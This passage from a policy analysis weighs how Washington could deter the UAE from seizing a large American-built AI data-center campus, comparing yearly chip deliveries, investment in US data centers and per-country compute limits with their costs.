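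A 200 MW campus is very unlikely to be decisive for anyone. A 5 GW campus more plausibly could be, particularly if AI starts to do most AI research while the campus still has a few percent of the world's chips. But deterrence depends on what the ruler believes, and a ruler who has spent years hearing American executives describe AI as the key to national power may overestimate what seizing the campus would gain.

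### Deliver the chips in yearly batches

Washington could prevent the dangerous period after a large delivery by having companies replace a quarter of the campus's chips each year. The chips would then be of four different ages and, if they lose 40 percent of their value a year, would together be worth about 54 percent as much as a new set. The threshold for 5 GW would fall from 43 to 24 percent, and the next batch would never be more than a year away.

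The import quota that Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 would have held the campus at around 4 GW if chips were replaced every four years. The quota allowed 500,000 chips a year, which would draw about 1 GW at about 2 kilowatts each. The July 2026 rule has no such limit, so Washington would have to negotiate or impose one.

The main cost of a check before each new gigawatt is delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay costs a 100 MW American data center $178 million over its life. If a similar figure applied in the UAE, a three-month check would cost about $1.8 billion per gigawatt, or $9 billion for the whole campus. Whoever owned the buildings waiting for chips would bear much of that loss, because Nvidia could sell the chips to another customer.

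Yearly batches would also tempt American officials to demand something else each year, such as weaker ties to China. Washington could reduce this risk by publishing a short list of conditions that concern only who controls the machines.

### Tie the campus to investment in America

The matching promise would be more useful if the UAE had to own a fixed share of each American data center before it received the chips for its own data center. If that share were half, each new gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would add about $19 billion to the Emirati assets that Washington could freeze.

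However, most of that $19 billion would be chips, which lose value as quickly as the ones in Abu Dhabi. The UAE would have to keep replacing the equipment in both countries, or its American data centers would soon be worth little more than their buildings and power connections. Stakes in the power plants and transmission lines that American data centers need would hold their value longer.

The United States would struggle to find electricity for 5 GW of matching data centers, which would need as much power as the Abu Dhabi campus. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also report growing local opposition to data centers, including proposals in several states to block new ones. If Washington held back chips for Abu Dhabi until the American sites were running, a lawsuit over a site in Virginia could delay the Abu Dhabi campus.

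The full match would also tie up $190 billion of Emirati investors' money in a single industry. Their ownership would give a foreign government influence over buildings where American companies keep their most valuable models, so Washington would probably want the investors to have no say in how the sites operate.

### Limit the share of any one host

Limiting the size of the campus would reduce the temptation to seize it. At 2.5 GW, the threshold is 22 percent in the starting case and 12 percent with chips of four different ages. American companies could build the other 2.5 GW in another country, preferably one that was unlikely to seize its campus at the same time, so two neighboring Gulf states would be a poor choice. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, warned that companies are drawn to places with cheap power and generous incentives, which may not be reliably aligned with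 American priorities.

The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule included a limit of this kind. It would have let the largest American cloud companies get a general authorization to build abroad if they kept no more than 7 percent of their AI compute in any one country outside a group of close allies. OpenAI rents most of its compute, so the rule would have applied mainly to its suppliers. But if OpenAI had followed the same limit and quadrupled its compute in 2026, it could have put about 480,000 H100-equivalents in the UAE, enough for the first phase of Stargate UAE but only about a quarter of the full gigawatt.

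The cost of building elsewhere depends on the war. Without counting the conflict, Phillips-Robins and colleagues ranked the UAE first among ten countries, with data centers worth 3.5 percent more over their lives than American ones. They put the lifetime value of a 100 MW American site at about $10 billion, so at that difference, moving 2.5 GW to the United States would cost roughly $9 billion. In their short-war scenario, UAE data centers are worth 1.7 percent less than American ones, and in a prolonged war they are worth 7.8 percent less. If either scenario is right, a limit might save the companies money.

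Some allies would be much slower than the UAE, where a data center takes an estimated 22 months to begin operating, compared with 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Each year of delay costs about $5.5 billion per gigawatt, so the delay from moving a gigawatt from the UAE to Germany would cost around $9 billion. Finland and Canada, which rank just behind the United States, would be better choices.

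A fixed limit would also weaken the incentive it was meant to protect, because a host that had reached it could expect only replacement chips and might turn to Huawei for more. A limit set as a share of world compute would avoid this because it would rise every year. A 2 percent limit would allow the UAE 1.0 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents today, and about 2.6 times as many in a year if recent growth continued.

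The two governments would have to agree on how to count the chips. In November 2026 the UAE and Qatar joined the United States and seven other partners in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, which proposes working groups on policy and security, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). The two governments could discuss the count in those groups. But the UAE currently has no limit and would want something in return for accepting one. Military protection written into a treaty might be enough, and it would also give the UAE more to lose by seizing the campus.
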